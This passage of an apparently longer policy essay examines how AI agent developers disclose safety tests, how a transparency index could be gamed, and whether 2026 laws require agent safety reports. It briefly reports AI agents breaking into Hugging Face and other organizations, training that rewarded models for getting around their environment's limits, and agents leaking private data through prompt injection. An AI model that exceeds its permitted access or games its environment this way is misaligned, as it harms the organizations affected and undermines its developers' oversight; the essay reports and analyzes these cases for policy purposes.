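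The incidents of 2026 provide better evidence of selection, though it is mixed. OpenAI asked two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to analyze the Hugging Face incident independently, and they produced 91 pages. But Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, which excludes the June alert and the 19 July break-in to OpenAI's own systems.

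OpenAI disclosed both in its own report. It also admitted that its training had sometimes rewarded models for getting around the limits of their environment. But it limited outside checking, so readers mostly have to rely on OpenAI's account of the weeks when the incident could still have been prevented.

Anthropic's conduct doesn't fit the accusation very well either. It told the public about intrusions that two of the victims hadn't noticed, when it could probably have dealt with those organizations quietly. But it started looking only after OpenAI's disclosure, and its post ends by listing how its own incidents differed. It called them closer to an "operational failure" than a failure of alignment, the model's tendency to behave as its developers intend. That may be fair, but Anthropic has an obvious interest in the distinction.

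Reports can also be missing for more innocent reasons, such as cost. A useful test needs a realistic copy of the places where people use the agent, which Staufer says is very hard to build. Cost is a good reason for small developers but a much weaker one for Microsoft or Salesforce.

Developers also withhold safety information for security reasons, as OpenAI said it did when it chose not to describe its outside prompt injection tests. Anthropic likewise withheld most of its transcripts to protect the organizations its models had broken into. It still reported how many runs went wrong, which models were involved and how each one behaved, without naming the victims.

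A lack of standards probably explains more. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, argue that transparency efforts will be unreliable until there are standards for reporting and analyzing AI incidents. Tests of agents have the same problem. If one vendor reports that its agent resisted 80% of attacks, buyers can't tell how hard the attacks were, and a competitor that publishes nothing may look safer. So no vendor wants to be the first to publish an unflattering number, even if all of them would be willing to under a common rule.

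Fear of legal action is a less innocent reason for not reporting, though an understandable one. In the week OpenAI published its technical report, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company over the incident, and other states' attorneys general asked it to preserve documents. OpenAI would probably have faced this anyway, since Hugging Face had already reported the break-in to law enforcement. But a company that finds an incident nobody else has noticed could decide it is better off keeping quiet. That would be selective disclosure as Staufer's team uses the term, even if the company wasn't trying to look safer than it was.

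"Safety-washing" is therefore too strong a word for most developers in the index. A company can't selectively report results it doesn't have, and many small developers probably have few. The suspicion applies best to companies with a published framework, the staff to run tests and a record of reporting some of the results. These companies are also among those that publish the most. Google, for example, had a card for Gemini 2.5 Computer Use but no agent-specific card for Gemini Enterprise.

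### Gaming an index

The 2024 team gave developers no scores, partly because an index could make selective disclosure worse. Casper and colleagues cited research on greenwashing, in which companies are selective in their environmental reports, and on "cosmetic compliance", in which companies follow rules for show.

A vendor could fill five of the eight safety fields in the 2025 index without running any safety tests. It could describe its guardrails and its sandbox in a sentence each, list the risks it considered, publish a coding score and link to a bug bounty program that covers all its products. A vague statement that the company "tests extensively" might fill a sixth field, as seems to have happened for at least four agents.

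A score based on the number of filled fields would also favor agents with known incidents, because an incident fills a field. The incident field is the only reason Claude Code has more filled fields than ChatGPT Agent. A scorecard could leave out that field or count incidents against the developer, but the second option would penalize developers that look for incidents and publish what they find, as Anthropic did in July.

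Staufer's team also warned that people could cite parts of the index to misrepresent what an agent can do or to make weak safety measures look acceptable. For instance, a vendor with four filled fields could truthfully advertise that it discloses more than most of its competitors, but readers would learn almost nothing about its agent from that claim. The team published every entry in full so that anyone can check such claims.

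Leaving out scores reduces the temptation to game an index but doesn't remove it. Journalists and the University of Cambridge's press office reported the entries as counts as soon as the paper came out, and a company may want to avoid being one of the 25 agents without safety results. If it had done no testing, the easiest honest way to fill the field would be to say so. The annotators would presumably then write "None" instead of "None found", and would no longer count the agent among those with no information.

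## Do the laws and agreements of 2026 require the missing reports?

The main AI laws of 2026 do not require anyone to publish safety tests of AI agents. The EU and three American states require companies that train very large models to report on those models. OpenAI will have to publish more about extreme risks, but Perplexity, HubSpot and Manus can keep publishing as little about their agents as they did in 2025.

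Staufer and colleagues concluded that voluntary reporting is not enough. Their index shows roughly what developers publish without being required to, because at the end of 2025 California's law had not yet taken effect and the European Commission could not yet fine model developers. Whether a newer rule would fill the empty fields depends on whom it binds, whether it covers the agent or only the model, and whether the public can read the resulting reports. Several of the rules set thresholds based on the number of calculations used to train a model, the highest being 10²⁶ (a hundred trillion trillion).

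| Rule | Whom it binds | Agent or model | What the public can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Developers of general-purpose models; safety testing only for the most advanced | Model | Summary of training data; sometimes a summary of a safety report |
| California SB 53, in force | Developers that trained a model above 10²⁶ operations; heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | Model | Safety framework; report on each new model |
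| New York RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Same as California | Model | Same as California; a state office may add more |
| Illinois SB 315, from 1 January 2027 | Same as California | Model | Same as California, plus a redacted audit report from 2028 |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Six companies that signed | Neither; it covers company controls | No test results that news reports mention |

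### The EU: documents for regulators and business customers

The EU's AI Act puts duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, meaning the company that develops the model and sells it in the EU under its own name. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, every provider must publish a summary of its training content and keep technical documentation that the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, can ask to see.

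Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate their models, including by testing them with deliberate attacks, and report serious incidents to the AI Office. The Act presumes such risk when training took more than 10²⁵ operations. These duties produce the kind of evidence that the 2025 index looked for, but the FAQ doesn't list the results among what providers must publish. The Commission has been able to enforce the duties with fines since 2 August 2026, though providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

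Companies can show that they comply with the EU AI Act by signing a code of practice. Signatories send documentation to companies that build on their models, normally within 14 days, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The code only recommends releasing the documentation publicly. For the most advanced models, the safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) goes a little further. Signatories publish summaries of their safety reports, but only where this is necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risks, which leaves a good deal to their judgment.

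HubSpot should therefore be able to get documents from OpenAI about the GPT model behind Breeze. The Commission's list of their contents includes intended tasks, technical specifications, integration and training data, but no safety test results. HubSpot doesn't have to publish any of these documents.

A company that modifies someone else's model can become a provider, but only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that trained the original. For a model trained with 10²⁵ operations, that is about 3.3 × 10²⁴. A company that only adds its own tools and instructions to a GPT model it accesses over the internet does no training. The small detector that Perplexity's researchers trained to spot prompt injections would fall far below the threshold.

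Agent builders still have duties under the Act's separate rules for AI systems, as PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* explains. The strictest of these duties apply to high-risk uses such as hiring, and the EU has postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, a July 2026 article in The National Law Review. A company using an agent to screen job applicants may eventually have to meet them, but they are poorly suited to a browser agent that sorts email and orders groceries.

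### California: reports on catastrophic risk

California's SB 53 comes closer to what the index called for, because it requires public documents. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a "frontier developer" as one that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

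Every frontier developer has to publish a report when it releases a new frontier model or substantially modifies an existing one. The basic report contains little more than the release date, supported languages, intended uses and a way to contact the company. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. A system card can serve as the report. Large developers also have to publish a safety framework and follow it, so OpenAI could now break the law by ignoring its Preparedness Framework.

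The definition of catastrophic risk is too narrow to include most of what can go wrong with a shopping or email agent. It covers a single incident that contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have helped someone make a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control. The last two describe things that agents do, so the legislature clearly had autonomous systems in mind, but it was concerned with disasters.

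If the law had been in force when OpenAI published its July 2025 card for ChatGPT Agent, and had counted the agent's model as new, OpenAI would have had to summarize its biology and hacking tests and the work of outside testers such as SecureBio. It could have left out the card's results on attacks that leaked private data about a third of the time, and on whether the agent asks before it buys something. An agent that sends someone's bank statements to a thief does real harm, but far less than a billion dollars' worth.

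SB 53 also requires reports when a developer releases a new frontier model, not a new product. If OpenAI puts a model it has already reported on into a new browser, it owes no new report, so the law probably would not have required the missing card for Atlas. Modifying the model for the product might trigger a report, but the law leaves the developer to explain in its own framework how much modification is enough.

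SB 53 would help even less to fill in the index's incident field. Frontier developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, but the reports are exempt from the public records law. From 2027 the office will publish an annual summary without names. The law also defines these incidents narrowly. The break-in at Hugging Face caused no reported deaths or injuries, so it would probably count only if OpenAI's agents had also deceived OpenAI in a way that made a catastrophe more likely.

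### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment brought the law close to California's. It defined large developers by the $500 million revenue line instead of computing power and cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The amended text does not require regular audits, although Matias and Zhang say the law does, in an article that links to an earlier bill.

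The version in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) shortens the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours. It also has a provision more useful for agents, which lets a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services consider "additional reporting or publication requirements" if they would help safety and transparency. The office could presumably use this power to ask OpenAI for tests of its agents without waiting for another law. Asking HubSpot would be harder, because the act's duties apply to frontier developers.

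Illinois went furthest in requiring outside checks. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, making Illinois the first state to require independent audits of large frontier AI developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Large frontier developers must hire an auditor every year from 1 January 2028, or within 90 days of qualifying as one if that is later.

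The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as the bill stood before the governor signed it, bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other. It also bars the developer from making payment depend on the audit's result. The auditor can read unredacted documents. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

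This audit requirement is much stronger than anything in the other two states, but the auditor only checks whether the company has complied with the law, including its own safety framework. The bill doesn't require the auditor to attack the company's products and measure how often the attacks work. In that respect, the audit resembles the SOC 2 reports that business vendors already buy. A company could pass by following a framework that doesn't mention its browser agent.

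Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that Illinois also copied New York's penalties and that only the attorney general can enforce them. A first fine of $1 million is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company large enough to be fined, though the publicity might cost the company more.

### The White House accord

President Trump and the heads of six companies signed a "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" on 29 September 2026. NDTV Profit reported that the companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, and that the accord is voluntary and unenforceable in court. The Associated Press described it in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The signatories agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. An auditor might well examine how a company tests its agents,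 but the accounts of the accord do not mention publishing the results.

The accord's six signatories were either already among the better-documented developers or not in the index. The accord increases oversight of OpenAI but does not address the companies whose entries are missing the most information.

### Four companies and five rules

The table applies each rule to four agents from the 2025 index, assuming that Perplexity, HubSpot and Manus have not used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model. That assumption fits the index's finding that only the large AI companies and Chinese developers run their own models.

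| Would the rule make the company publish a safety evaluation of its agent? | OpenAI: ChatGPT Agent | Perplexity: Comet | HubSpot: Breeze | Manus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code | No; it tests the model and reports mainly to the AI Office | No | No | No |
| California SB 53 | Partly; catastrophic risks only, and only for a new or substantially modified model | No | No | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Partly, as in California, unless the state office asks for more | No | No | No |
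| Illinois SB 315 | Partly, as in California, plus an audit of compliance from 2028 | No | No | No |
| White House accord | No; OpenAI signed, but the accord is voluntary | No; did not sign | No; did not sign | No; did not sign |

Of the four, only OpenAI must publish any safety information under these rules, and it had already published the fullest report on an agent. Even "partly" overstates how far the rules require the missing reports, because OpenAI could comply without testing how ChatGPT Agent behaves on a malicious web page.

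The laws may still help in ways the table doesn't show. A large developer that materially changes its safety framework has to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, so it can't quietly drop the framework. The laws also forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which should make safety-washing riskier for the largest companies. But half of the agents in the 2025 index already came from developers with a safety framework, and the index's most serious gaps were in test results.

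### Where the thresholds fall

The thresholds do roughly what the legislatures wanted. California's findings describe an intention to track the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models exceed 10²⁶ operations so far, and cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Many of those 200 models could come from companies that the laws already bind.

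A builder is unlikely to pass the computing threshold by accident. The American laws count the computing power used for later modifications, but California and New York define a frontier developer as one that has itself used, or intends to use, more than 10²⁶ operations. A startup that fine-tunes someone else's large model therefore doesn't inherit the original developer's total.

The state laws can also apply to developers abroad if people in those states can use their models. Alibaba and ByteDance earn more than $500 million, so their obligations depend on how much computing power they have used. A Chinese startup that trained a large enough model but earned less than that would have to publish only the basic report, which contains no safety results. Any report would cover the developer's model, while the index's empty entries for Mobile-Agent and Kimi OK Computer are about the agents.

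HubSpot's revenue was about $2.6 billion in 2024, more than five times the revenue threshold for a large developer, but it is exempt because it didn't train the model it uses. The laws therefore treat a company with thousands of business customers the same way as a startup with ten employees, as long as both use another company's model.

California's Department of Technology has to recommend any changes to the law's definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. Its recommendations are meant to keep the definitions aimed at models and developers "at the frontier", so the review is more likely to raise or refine the threshold than to extend the law to agent builders.

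### The case for duties on agent builders

Only the builder can test the finished agent before customers get it. Matias and Zhang argue that regulation built on computing power "cannot account for AI agents", and propose criteria based on an agent's autonomy, its tools and where people use it. They also want every company involved in deploying a model to report incidents, because a developer that releases its model openly can't see what happens to it afterward.

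One of their examples is a June 2026 demonstration by University of Toronto researchers that AI models running on local machines could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. They also point out that by early 2026 people had downloaded hundreds of thousands of tools for AI agents, and that about half of the downloads were for agents designed to work in unconstrained environments. The download figures suggest that the agents in use go well beyond the products of a few large laboratories, though they don't show how many people rely on these agents.

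Some people who oppose broad AI laws still accept rules for particular uses. In Business Standard's *AI agents raise safety concerns* (2026), Chetan Mangalwedhe, who runs the Indian company TalentiFi-X, says that India mostly deploys models made elsewhere. He thinks a blanket law would burden the startups that build on them. In almost the reverse of the American state laws, he would set binding rules for deployed systems in hiring, credit, insurance and public services, and leave the models to voluntary standards.

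Srinivas Padmanabhuni, chief technology officer of AiEnsured, goes further in the same article and calls for an independent regulator that can demand tests, investigate incidents and delay releases, at least for high-risk and frontier AI. As a testing specialist, he would probably gain from this, but he has a point that an industry body without these powers can't hold its members to account.

A rule that applied to all vendors would also remove the risk of being the first to publish an unflattering result, but buyers could compare the results only if the tests were similar.

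### The case against

The most common objection to requiring these reports is cost. Even a modest report could be a serious burden for a startup that changes its agent every few weeks. A law could avoid much of this burden by applying only above a certain revenue or number of users, or only to agents that can act unattended and send data outside the company. A ten-person firm that sets up an agent on Zapier's platform should not have to test the platform itself.

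Some of the riskiest agents come from small developers, so any exemption for small firms would probably leave out some agents that most need testing. Manus and Browser Use had far fewer resources than Microsoft, and the 2025 index rated Browser Use near the top of its autonomy scale. A short report on an agent's default settings and its least restrictive ones, without an outside audit, seems a reasonable minimum for small firms.

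The second worry is that developers would publish reports that comply with the law but contain little information. According to a California State Assembly analysis, SB 53 doesn't set particular standards for its disclosures. Developers have to explain whether and how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, and a few bland paragraphs might be enough. Under an agent law written the same way, developers could fill every empty field in the index with statements that they "take safety seriously". The law would need to require specifics, such as the model version, the agent's permissions during the test, the number of attacks and how many succeeded. Illinois at least requires machine-readable summaries, which are easier to compare but not more informative.

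Lawmakers would also have trouble writing good, specific requirements now. Researchers disagree about how well test results for one combination of model and scaffolding apply to another, and an attack that works this month may fail next month. A law that named particular benchmarks would soon encourage companies to train for them. Letting a regulator update the requirements, as New York's office can for frontier developers, seems more sensible than listing tests in the statute.

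The security objection is weaker because the state laws already let developers redact information to protect cybersecurity, trade secrets or public safety. Developers must describe the kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the full version for five years. In Illinois, the auditor also sees the full version. HubSpot could publish the number of successful injection attempts and withhold their wording.
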